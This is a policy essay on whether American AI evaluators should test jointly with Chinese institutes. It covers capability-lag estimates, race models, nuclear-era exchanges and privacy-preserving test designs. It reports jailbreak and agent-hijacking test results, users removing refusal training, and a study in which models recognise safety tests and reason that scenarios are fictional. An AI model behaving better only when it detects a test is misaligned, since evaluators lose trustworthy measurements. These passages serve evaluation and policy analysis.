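By the most recent estimate, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day for every day without a better open-weight model, so any such estimate depends partly on its date.

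The US testing centre found a much wider gap in the spring. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and judged it about eight months behind. CAISI used a statistical method from exam marking that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task.

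DeepSeek's own report had implied a gap of about two months. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because the two organisations chose different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so I trust the private ones more.

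Chinese estimates of the gap tend to be small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin, dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who puts it at two to three months. It also reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the performance gap fell from 15% early in the year to about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. It is hard to convert that percentage into a time lag without knowing how fast scores are rising.

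The gap in hacking ability, which matters most to the security objection, seems to be wider than the general gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer exercises in simulated computer networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated corporate network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, the research group where Barry works, has also averaged the general lag over longer periods, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured it by the length of the tasks that models can finish.

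| Source | What it compared with the best closed or American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
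| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |

These estimates mostly compare public models, and laboratories in either country may have stronger ones in testing. Some rows measure open-weight models in general, which are only a stand-in for Chinese ones. The estimates suggest a gap between American and Chinese models of three to five months overall in December 2026, and perhaps six or seven in hacking. The gap between unreleased models is much less certain.

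### What Chinese developers can already learn

Chinese developers can learn a lot about American models without joining any test. They can query the models through proxy services and train on the answers. They can read system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Research papers explain many training and testing techniques, although American companies keep some of their most valuable ones secret. Chinese developers can also download American open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, and study the weights.

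The American government publishes test results too. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a Moonshot model with leading American models running without their usual safeguards. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Another test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

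Anyone in Beijing can read those scores on NIST's website. If CAISI had sent them to a Chinese institute under a testing agreement, the institute would have gained at most a few days' notice.

The same results show where a leak could matter. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that publicly sold American models have safeguards that block much of this work, so a developer copying them would collect few good examples of it. Public access therefore leaves Chinese developers short of examples in the area where the security stakes are highest, and a tester using a model without safeguards could collect them.

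### When a leak would add much

A leak adds little if the model is due for release next month, if the score will soon appear in a system card, or if the recipient can't use what was leaked. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A Chinese laboratory that picked up an American training idea might therefore lack the computing power to use it at full scale. But an idea for saving computing power would be worth more to a Chinese laboratory than to its American rivals.

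The loss is much larger when the material works immediately, whatever model the recipient has. Examples include an exploit for an unpatched flaw and the method behind December's cryptographic discovery. A good method for eliciting hacking capabilities could also improve existing Chinese models. The three-month or eight-month gap is a poor measure of the harm from leaking these items.

UK AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have those months to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a leak cut a six-month lag to three months, defenders would lose half their preparation time. Some of those defenders would be in China, because criminals anywhere can use a model once its developer publishes the weights.

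The gap between American and Chinese models affects the case for including China as well as the case against it. If Chinese models are close behind, a leak adds little, and foreign governments have more reason to want to know what those models can do. If they are far behind, a leak could add a great deal, and their dangers are less urgent. A critic who stresses both a long American lead and immediate danger from Chinese models therefore has to explain how both can be true, perhaps by pointing to a particular ability such as hacking.

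### What race models say about knowing a rival's progress

Joint testing could make the world more dangerous even if no technology leaked. If each side learned exactly how strong the other's AI systems were, one or both might cut corners on safety to get ahead. Several researchers have used mathematical models to study whether this would happen.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity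 between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can let it win and expect a payoff of (1 − e)s, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, win the race, and expect about s − Δ. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is greater than e, so it takes very few precautions when it knows a rival is close behind.

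With two countries, e = 1 and µ = 2, if both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader is ahead by 1 or more, it can choose complete safety. Averaged over all the capabilities the countries might have, the chance of disaster is 42% when both know the gap. It would be 33% if each country knew only its own capability. It would be zero if neither knew even its own, because cutting safety would improve a country's chance of winning too little to justify the risk.

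Armstrong and colleagues concluded that ignorance of all capabilities is safest. That finding has little bearing on joint testing, since developers already know roughly how capable their own models are. Learning rivals' capabilities as well makes the race safer in some cases and more dangerous in others. In a less hostile race, with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78% when each country knows only its own capability to 67% when all countries know everyone's.

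In that model the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, after subtracting any performance given up for safety, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's chances. A lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and a chance above 99% if m is 10.

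In their model, states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The calming effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. The race is also more dangerous when the loser's conduct has more influence on safety. This seems close to the real situation with AI, since the country in second place will deploy its models too.

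Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American race to build an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. A Chinese test showing that an American model was weaker than Beijing feared might similarly calm Chinese planners, if they believed the result.

The results depend heavily on the models' assumptions that there is one prize, that precautions always slow a country down, and that countries choose their safety levels without being able to make a deal. If the prize were instead a series of small advantages, being slightly behind would matter less and countries would have less reason to cut safety. The models also treat capability as fixed, so learning about a rival's progress never helps a country catch up. They therefore apply to sharing scores, but hardly at all to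 sharing a model or a method.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and lets firms decide when to stop advancing. If the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals do. When firms can't observe clearly who has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will quit first. Better information about rivals would help, because a firm could stop without fear of being the only one.

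A leak that closes the gap, however, could lead a second country to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country uses such a technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more useful kind of sharing, in which the leader gives its rival some technical discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue another technology. Such a pact can last without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap.

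### What the United States can test without China

If American testers could learn all they needed about Chinese models on their own, they would lose little by excluding China. They can learn a lot this way. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

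That November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Its answers in Chinese were heavily censored and agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 without the company's help by running the weights on rented chips, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm it had set the model up correctly.

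All of these tests came after release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when the public was already using the model. The way the model was hosted restricted them to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. In one of ten attempts, it completed the entire simulated attack on a corporate network with no active defenders.

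Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. When the US government objected to Fable in June, Anthropic could switch it off. Moonshot can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Only a test before release could keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these are also the tests the United States and its allies are least able to run alone.

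Foreign testers can't examine closed Chinese models before launch, and afterwards can use them only through an interface that the developer or Beijing could close. Admitting a Chinese institute to joint testing would not by itself solve either problem, because Chinese developers would still have to agree to a test. But without some arrangement of this kind, foreign testers have no agreed way to request one.

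Outside testing may also become less reliable. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models almost never recognised safety tests until recently, but within a few months came close to American models in recognising them. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Its developer could help testers check for this by supplying earlier versions and training records, neither of which comes with the weights.

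### What talks reveal, and why Beijing might refuse

Some information about Chinese AI comes only from people. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former senior American officials think AI talks with China would help US national security, even if they were only talks for the sake of talking. One of them, Jeannette Chu, who was senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Chu thinks refusing to talk would make it harder for Washington to understand and exploit China's vulnerabilities.

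This judgement comes from diplomatic experience and is hard to test, but it is plausible. An American specialist who spent a day with testers from CAICT could learn which dangers worry them, what they can't measure and whether developers listen to them. Studying a model's weights could not reveal that. Excluding Chinese state bodies therefore means losing intelligence as well as safety.

Chu's argument would also give Chinese officials a good reason to refuse joint testing. If Washington wants contact to find and exploit weaknesses, American critics' objection to Chinese testers also applies to American ones. An American institute with early access to a Chinese model could look for flaws and report them to the NSA. The American and British institutes already work with their countries' security services.

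American officials have given Beijing further grounds for suspicion. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department runs CAISI and administers export controls. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that a bad result would lead to new restrictions on its business, or at least be used to promote its competitors.

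Beijing's public complaints are about American AI policy in general, but they are consistent with this fear. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, while urging Washington to keep its limits on chip sales there. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the proposal a Cold War playbook.

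Chinese distrust limits what the United States could expect in return for sharing. A Chinese institute that withheld its best methods and unreleased models, for the same reasons as the Americans, would have less to offer. The distrust is not a refusal to talk, however. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

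### When sharing pays

The costs and benefits fit into a simple inequality. A government should share an item with a Chinese institute if

**q × B > n × t × H**

Here q is the chance that sharing works as intended, such as by leading China to fix a dangerous model or send back a useful finding, and B is the benefit if it does. The chance that the item is new to China is n, the chance that a new item reaches someone who would misuse it is t, and the harm that would follow is H. B and H have to be in the same units, such as expected damage from cyberattacks.

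A cautious government would set t at 1 for any Chinese state institute. Sharing is then worthwhile if B is greater than (n/q) × H. If a general method for measuring errors in tests has a 10% chance of being new to China and a 50% chance of doing some good, the benefit needs to exceed only a fifth of the possible harm, which is itself small. For an unreleased model without safeguards, n is close to 1. If the chance of a useful result is 20%, the benefit would have to exceed about five times the harm, and the harm could be very large.

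These probabilities are invented, but they show which estimates matter. A government can often find n by checking what is already public. For a model, H depends heavily on the size of the American lead. A complete copy would save China up to 93 days on Raschka's estimate and about eight months on CAISI's, which is more than two and a half times as long. The copy might save more time if it also sped up later research. But even the smaller figure is probably enough to rule out sharing an unreleased model, given how large B would have to be to justify it.

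For test methods and scores, n and H are often small, so the decision depends mainly on q and B. Those are the hardest to estimate, because China has never taken part in the network's joint tests and no one knows whether a Chinese developer would delay a release over a foreign finding. B also has to include the effect on competition, which in the race models could make it negative. If a shared score led both countries to believe they were nearly level in a winner-takes-all race, they might both cut their precautions, and sharing it would be a mistake even if it contained nothing useful to China's army.

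## What earlier technical exchanges between rivals leaked

No Chinese institute has taken part in joint AI testing, so any estimate of how much would leak is partly guesswork. The closest evidence comes from work that American scientists and engineers did with Chinese and Soviet counterparts on nuclear weapons and rockets. Participants and investigators have left a fair record of what each side learned.

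### The US-China laboratory exchange

In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began a technical exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. CAEP was part of the military programme, so sharing material with it meant sharing it with the military, and the Americans relied on limiting what they discussed.

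The State Department set the limits of the U.S.-China lab-to-lab exchange in 1994. Officials from six government bodies had to approve each topic, and they settled on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, monitoring a ban on nuclear tests, and related atmospheric science. They later added export controls. The main project was a demonstration in July 1998 at a civilian institute near Beijing. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), by Prindle, who managed Sandia's China programmes, reports that the Chinese supplied a vault-type room, the nuclear material in it and instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and accounting software, all of which help a country detect plutonium theft but don't help anyone build a bomb.

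CAEP proposed that the exchanges cover more subjects, including shock-wave physics, laser fusion and computational physics, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, also wanted to include basic science and weapons safety, but Washington refused.

The laboratories also limited what visitors could see. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes the rules at Livermore. Chinese visitors could not enter classified work areas, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. Counterintelligence officers checked the visitors' backgrounds, briefed American scientists before trips to China and questioned them afterwards. The Americans travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. The programme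 paid for the equivalent of about two full-time scientists at each laboratory, and each country covered its own costs.

The Chinese also had secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording the ground tremors from mining in both countries, so that monitors could tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders work out the size of past explosions.

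The fear that these contacts would be used to gather intelligence was reasonable, and the best-documented gain was American. Hecker reports that three of the five Americans who visited China's test site at Lop Nur in 1990, before the formal exchange, were associated with intelligence analysis, and that the Chinese knew they were not weapons scientists. A former Los Alamos director had brought home rock samples from an earlier visit. According to a history from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of China's weapons more precisely.

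### What the Cox committee alleged

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee soon widened its inquiry to include nuclear espionage. The public version of its report appeared in May 1999. The chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* accuses China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads over two decades, through espionage, published research and "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists.

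*The Cox Report and the US* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's narrower charges against the exchange itself. The committee said CAEP's senior managers had visited American laboratories at least twice in the mid-to-late 1990s "to acquire information and collect intelligence". It said visits and conferences also let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official meetings and pick out people to target. It added that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against the benefits.

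China almost certainly stole nuclear secrets. According to Hecker's summary, an intelligence review panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including at least basic design information about the W-88, a compact warhead on American submarine missiles. The panel thought the information had probably sped up later Chinese work, but that China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It found no sign yet of any effect on China's deployed missiles. Johnston and colleagues quote the panel's admission that it could not tell how much China owed to espionage, scientific contacts, publications, press leaks or its own research.

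China can't have got the W-88 information from the exchange, which held its first workshops in 1996, because the main evidence of the theft came from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in 1995. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out. Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in the 1980s, and the physicist Peter Lee pleaded guilty in 1997 to having told Chinese scientists about classified laser research during a trip to China in 1985. Lee disclosed the research in the sort of unofficial conversation that worried the committee.

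The most famous suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the government fired in March 1999. Prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an insecure computer, not with giving it to China. After Lee had spent nine months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count, a judge released him with an apology. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious, but Lee committed them as an employee with access to secrets, and they had nothing to do with Chinese visitors.

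Several critics thought the committee had overreached. Two of its Democratic members, John Spratt and Norman Dicks, objected to its reliance on worst cases, according to the Arms Control Association. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, complained that the committee did not try to weigh the costs of scientific contact against the benefits. Di Capua, who worked on Chinese affairs at Livermore, wrote in the Stanford assessment that the talks never came close to information useful to China's weapons programme.

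Di Capua and Hecker both had a stake in defending the exchange, and the Stanford authors acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might be classified. But no one has publicly traced a leaked secret to the 1990s programme in the 27 years since. The record shows espionage alongside the exchange and at least one disclosure through the looser contacts of the 1980s. This supports tight control over which subjects scientists may discuss, but gives little support to a ban on meetings between them.

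The exchange may still have helped China in a way that counterintelligence officers would not notice. Hecker believes that Chinese scientists cared less about particular American designs than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer codes against the results. CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Most of that learning came through published work and Chinese scientists who had studied or worked abroad, so cancelling the exchange could not have stopped it. But a critic could fairly reply that such know-how has military value even when every fact discussed is unclassified.

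### The leak through the satellite companies

American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets in the 1990s because it was much cheaper, and the clearest leak from those launches came from private engineers who were trying to fix a rocket. After a rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral failed in 1996, Chinese engineers blamed a fault in its guidance unit, but some of the flight data didn't fit that explanation. The insurer asked for an independent review, which a Loral employee chaired. The review team faxed its preliminary report to the Chinese before Loral had asked the US government for permission. The report suggested a different fault in the same unit, which Chinese engineers then confirmed and corrected.

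Hughes, another satellite maker, had also shared findings from failed launches without a licence for the investigation. According to Hecker, Loral later paid $14 million to settle the government's case, and Hughes paid $32 million. How much this helped China's missiles is uncertain. Johnston and colleagues thought the guidance correction could in principle apply to a mobile missile but probably wouldn't, because missiles and satellite launchers work under different conditions. They suspected the Chinese gained more from watching Western engineers investigate a failure rigorously.

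Commercial pressure drove this leak. The companies and their insurer needed the next launch to work, and the rules on what they could share were unclear. The weapons laboratories discussed a much more dangerous subject, but officials approved every topic.

### How the laboratory exchange ended

China ended the exchange. Chinese institutes began postponing joint work in February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became public. The head of arms control at China's foreign ministry cancelled a visit to Sandia, saying that the presence of a Chinese official at an American weapons laboratory would only inflame passions.

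Both governments later showed interest in starting again. The Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research wanted a letter from the US Energy Department stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear security agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". A former head of CAEP told Hecker that the espionage charges had humiliated China's weapons scientists too, because even friends and relatives came to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements.

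American and Chinese civilian institutes kept working together. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries' specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. But the United States lost most of its contact with China's nuclear weapons programme, while the China Academy of Engineering Physics continued to work with Russian weapons institutes on science relevant to weapons. Today even the civilian contacts are mostly unofficial. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports that rivalry has derailed official engagement, although experts from the two countries met near Beijing in July (NTI 2026).

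China's arsenal has since grown to perhaps 600 warheads. Ending the exchange did not prevent that growth, and continuing it probably would not have either, because its purpose was to secure nuclear material and prepare for arms control.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed these locks around 1960, partly because it kept weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an ally might have seized them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that Washington shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Early locks were simple enough to explain without exposing the weapons they protected, and Washington could keep its own codes and later designs secret.

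This sharing is not known to have harmed the United States. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so locks on Soviet weapons protected them as well. The main argument against sharing is that a government with reliable locks may feel safer spreading its weapons among more units, which could make them harder to destroy in a war. American planners evidently thought the benefit was worth that risk.

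American officials decided differently about China. In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists at Lop Nur asked Harold Agnew, a visiting American and former director of Los Alamos, for help with locks for nuclear weapons. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted. The treaty bars its nuclear-armed members from handing over nuclear weapons or control of them, which arguably does not cover locks.

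The refusal left a danger in place. Los Alamos concluded in 1994 that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures to keep them safe. Chinese designers had apparently not made sure that the weapons would avoid a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally detonated at a single point. Los Alamos also thought that China might by then have obtained help with locks from Russia. If so, the American refusal had delayed the safety benefit and let Russia build the relationship with China instead, without keeping the technology from China.

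### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. They had agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration suspected Soviet cheating. American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from distant ground tremors, whose strength depends on the rock as well as the bomb. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada in August, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September.

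The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb:

1. The team lowers a long electrical cable into a second hole, roughly ten metres from the one that holds the bomb.
2. It sends a rapid series of pulses down the cable. Each pulse reflects from the far end, and the time it takes to return gives the cable's length.
3. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable further and further up. The pulses return sooner and sooner, which shows how fast the shock is spreading.
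4. Analysts compare that speed with the known behaviour of shock waves in the same rock to calculate the yield.

The last step uses a scaling rule. In identical rock, both the distance a shock travels and the time it takes grow with the cube root of the yield. If the shock from a 1-kiloton explosion travels 4.5 metres in half a millisecond, a 125-kiloton explosion would produce a matching shock at 22.5 metres after 2.5 milliseconds, because the cube root of 125 is 5. Analysts find the yield that makes the two curves line up, which requires no knowledge of the bomb's design.

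*Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* notes that hydrodynamic monitoring is more intrusive than seismic monitoring because the visitors have to work at a secret site and learn about its rock. A cable near the bomb can also pick up the electrical pulse from the explosion, which contains clues to the weapon's design. The two sides limited that risk by keeping the weapon out of the visitors' view and agreeing in advance where the cables would go. Under rules they adopted in 1990, the host could also install devices to block signals unrelated to yield.

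No public evidence suggests that the United States or the Soviet Union learned the other's weapon designs through these exchanges. The two countries ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990, along with a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) credits the wider negotiations with producing new inspection procedures and changing attitudes about Soviet compliance.

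The visits may not have been strictly necessary. Many seismologists thought distant measurements were good enough and, once properly calibrated, could be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3. A reading of 150 kilotons would then mean a true yield of roughly 115 to 195 kilotons. But a measurement at the test site could settle the political dispute in a way that an argument among American experts could not.

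The experiment worked because both sides wanted one number and could design the measurement around it. People developing methods to limit what an AI tester sees have a similar aim. But AI testers seldom want a single number. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, for example, they usually have to watch it try.

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress took a much blunter approach to working with China in space. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending law. The clause bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress has kept renewing the ban, though later versions allow an exception if NASA first certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology or information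 with security implications. The ban does not cover multilateral work.

It is hard to show that the amendment protected anything, because a prevented leak leaves no record and NASA was doing little with China in 2011 that the law could have stopped. China has since landed a spacecraft on the far side of the Moon, put a rover on Mars and finished building its own space station. It didn't need NASA for any of this, but it might have advanced even faster with NASA's help, so these successes don't prove that cooperation would have been harmless.

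The Wolf Amendment's drawbacks are easier to find, though most are modest. Cautious officials tend to apply a broad ban more widely than it requires. In 2013, NASA staff cited the law when they barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets. NASA backed down after some American astronomers announced a boycott and Representative Frank Wolf, the law's author, said it did not apply to individual scientists. When China invited foreign researchers to study its Moon rocks in 2023, NASA had to notify Congress before scientists it funded could apply.

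The amendment also doesn't cover the route by which missile-related knowledge had reached China. That knowledge came from Loral and Hughes, which were companies, and limiting NASA's spending doesn't restrict what companies tell their customers. A similar ban on CAISI would leave American AI developers free to talk to Chinese institutes unless export law stopped them. The certification test is also lopsided, because officials must judge whether an activity carries any risk but not whether its benefit would be larger. An official who followed it strictly would refuse an activity even if the benefit far exceeded the risk.

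### Why AI is different

These cases are mildly encouraging for supporters of joint testing, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. The most important difference is how easily someone can use what they steal. Even with information about the W-88, China needed plutonium, factories, skilled designers and nuclear tests to turn it into a warhead. Johnston and colleagues doubted that even stolen computer codes would let China deploy a new design without testing it. Hecker still regards China's record of only 45 or 46 tests, against 1,054 for the United States, as the main limit on its weapons. By contrast, whoever copies an AI model's weights can run them on rented chips the same day. The small military effect of past espionage is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a leaked model, but better evidence about the effect of leaked general advice on testing.

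Governments owned the bombs, test sites and laboratories, so they could order scientists to cooperate and decide exactly what visitors saw. Private companies own the leading AI models and have to consider customers, competitors and investors, so their position is closer to Loral's than to that of Los Alamos. A careful agreement between governments would not by itself control what a company's engineers tell a Chinese client while fixing a problem.

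Safety knowledge is also harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons. Locks and software that counts plutonium don't make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues contrast these with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers have people rate a model's answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model better behaved but also more useful.

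Even in nuclear work, the line between safety and weapons development was not perfectly clear. When Hecker visited CAEP in October 1994, the hosts said that China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer. That same week, CAEP carried out a test at Lop Nur without telling the visitors. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang has since found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads. Zhang also found that the test China credited with a major safety improvement, a less sensitive explosive, came only in 1996. American officials could still keep the exchange safe because accounting for plutonium is far removed from designing a warhead. A method for getting past a model's safeguards is much closer to an attack, so the good record of the laboratory exchange is little reason to share such a method.

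## Ways to test without handing over the model or the test

Unlike the weapons laboratories, AI testers can't choose a harmless subject, because they want to measure dangerous abilities. But they can limit what each side sees during a test. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the tester wants to keep its questions secret because a model that has trained on the questions produces meaningless scores. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the usual ways of giving outsiders access to a model don't protect either side's secrets well enough, especially the tester's.

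| Arrangement | What the tester gets | What the developer sees | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised queries | The model's answers | Every question | Routine; two rival companies tried it in 2025 |
| Protected hardware | The answers, or only a score | None of the questions | Pilots in 2024 and 2026 |
| Neutral host | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree | None known for unreleased American and Chinese models |
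| Parallel testing | The other side's verdict | The questions, once the test begins | None known between rival states |

### Supervised queries

In the most familiar arrangement, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets named testers send it questions. The two sides agree on a test plan, and the developer opens an account for each tester, sets a quota and records all the traffic. An inspector compares the log with the plan and closes the account of any tester who departs from it.

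A quota works better if it limits the length of answers as well as their number. A cap of 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each would give someone trying to copy the model at most 10 million tokens, compared with 2 billion from 200,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. But a cap that tight would rule out most tests of agents, which need many tokens to finish a task.

Both sides can still cheat. The tester can hide a search for real software flaws in a hacking test, and the log may not reveal it. The developer can save the questions for training, or connect the tester to a weaker model than the one it plans to sell. If that model is much weaker, the tester could detect the swap by repeating some of the questions, but only after the real model is on sale.

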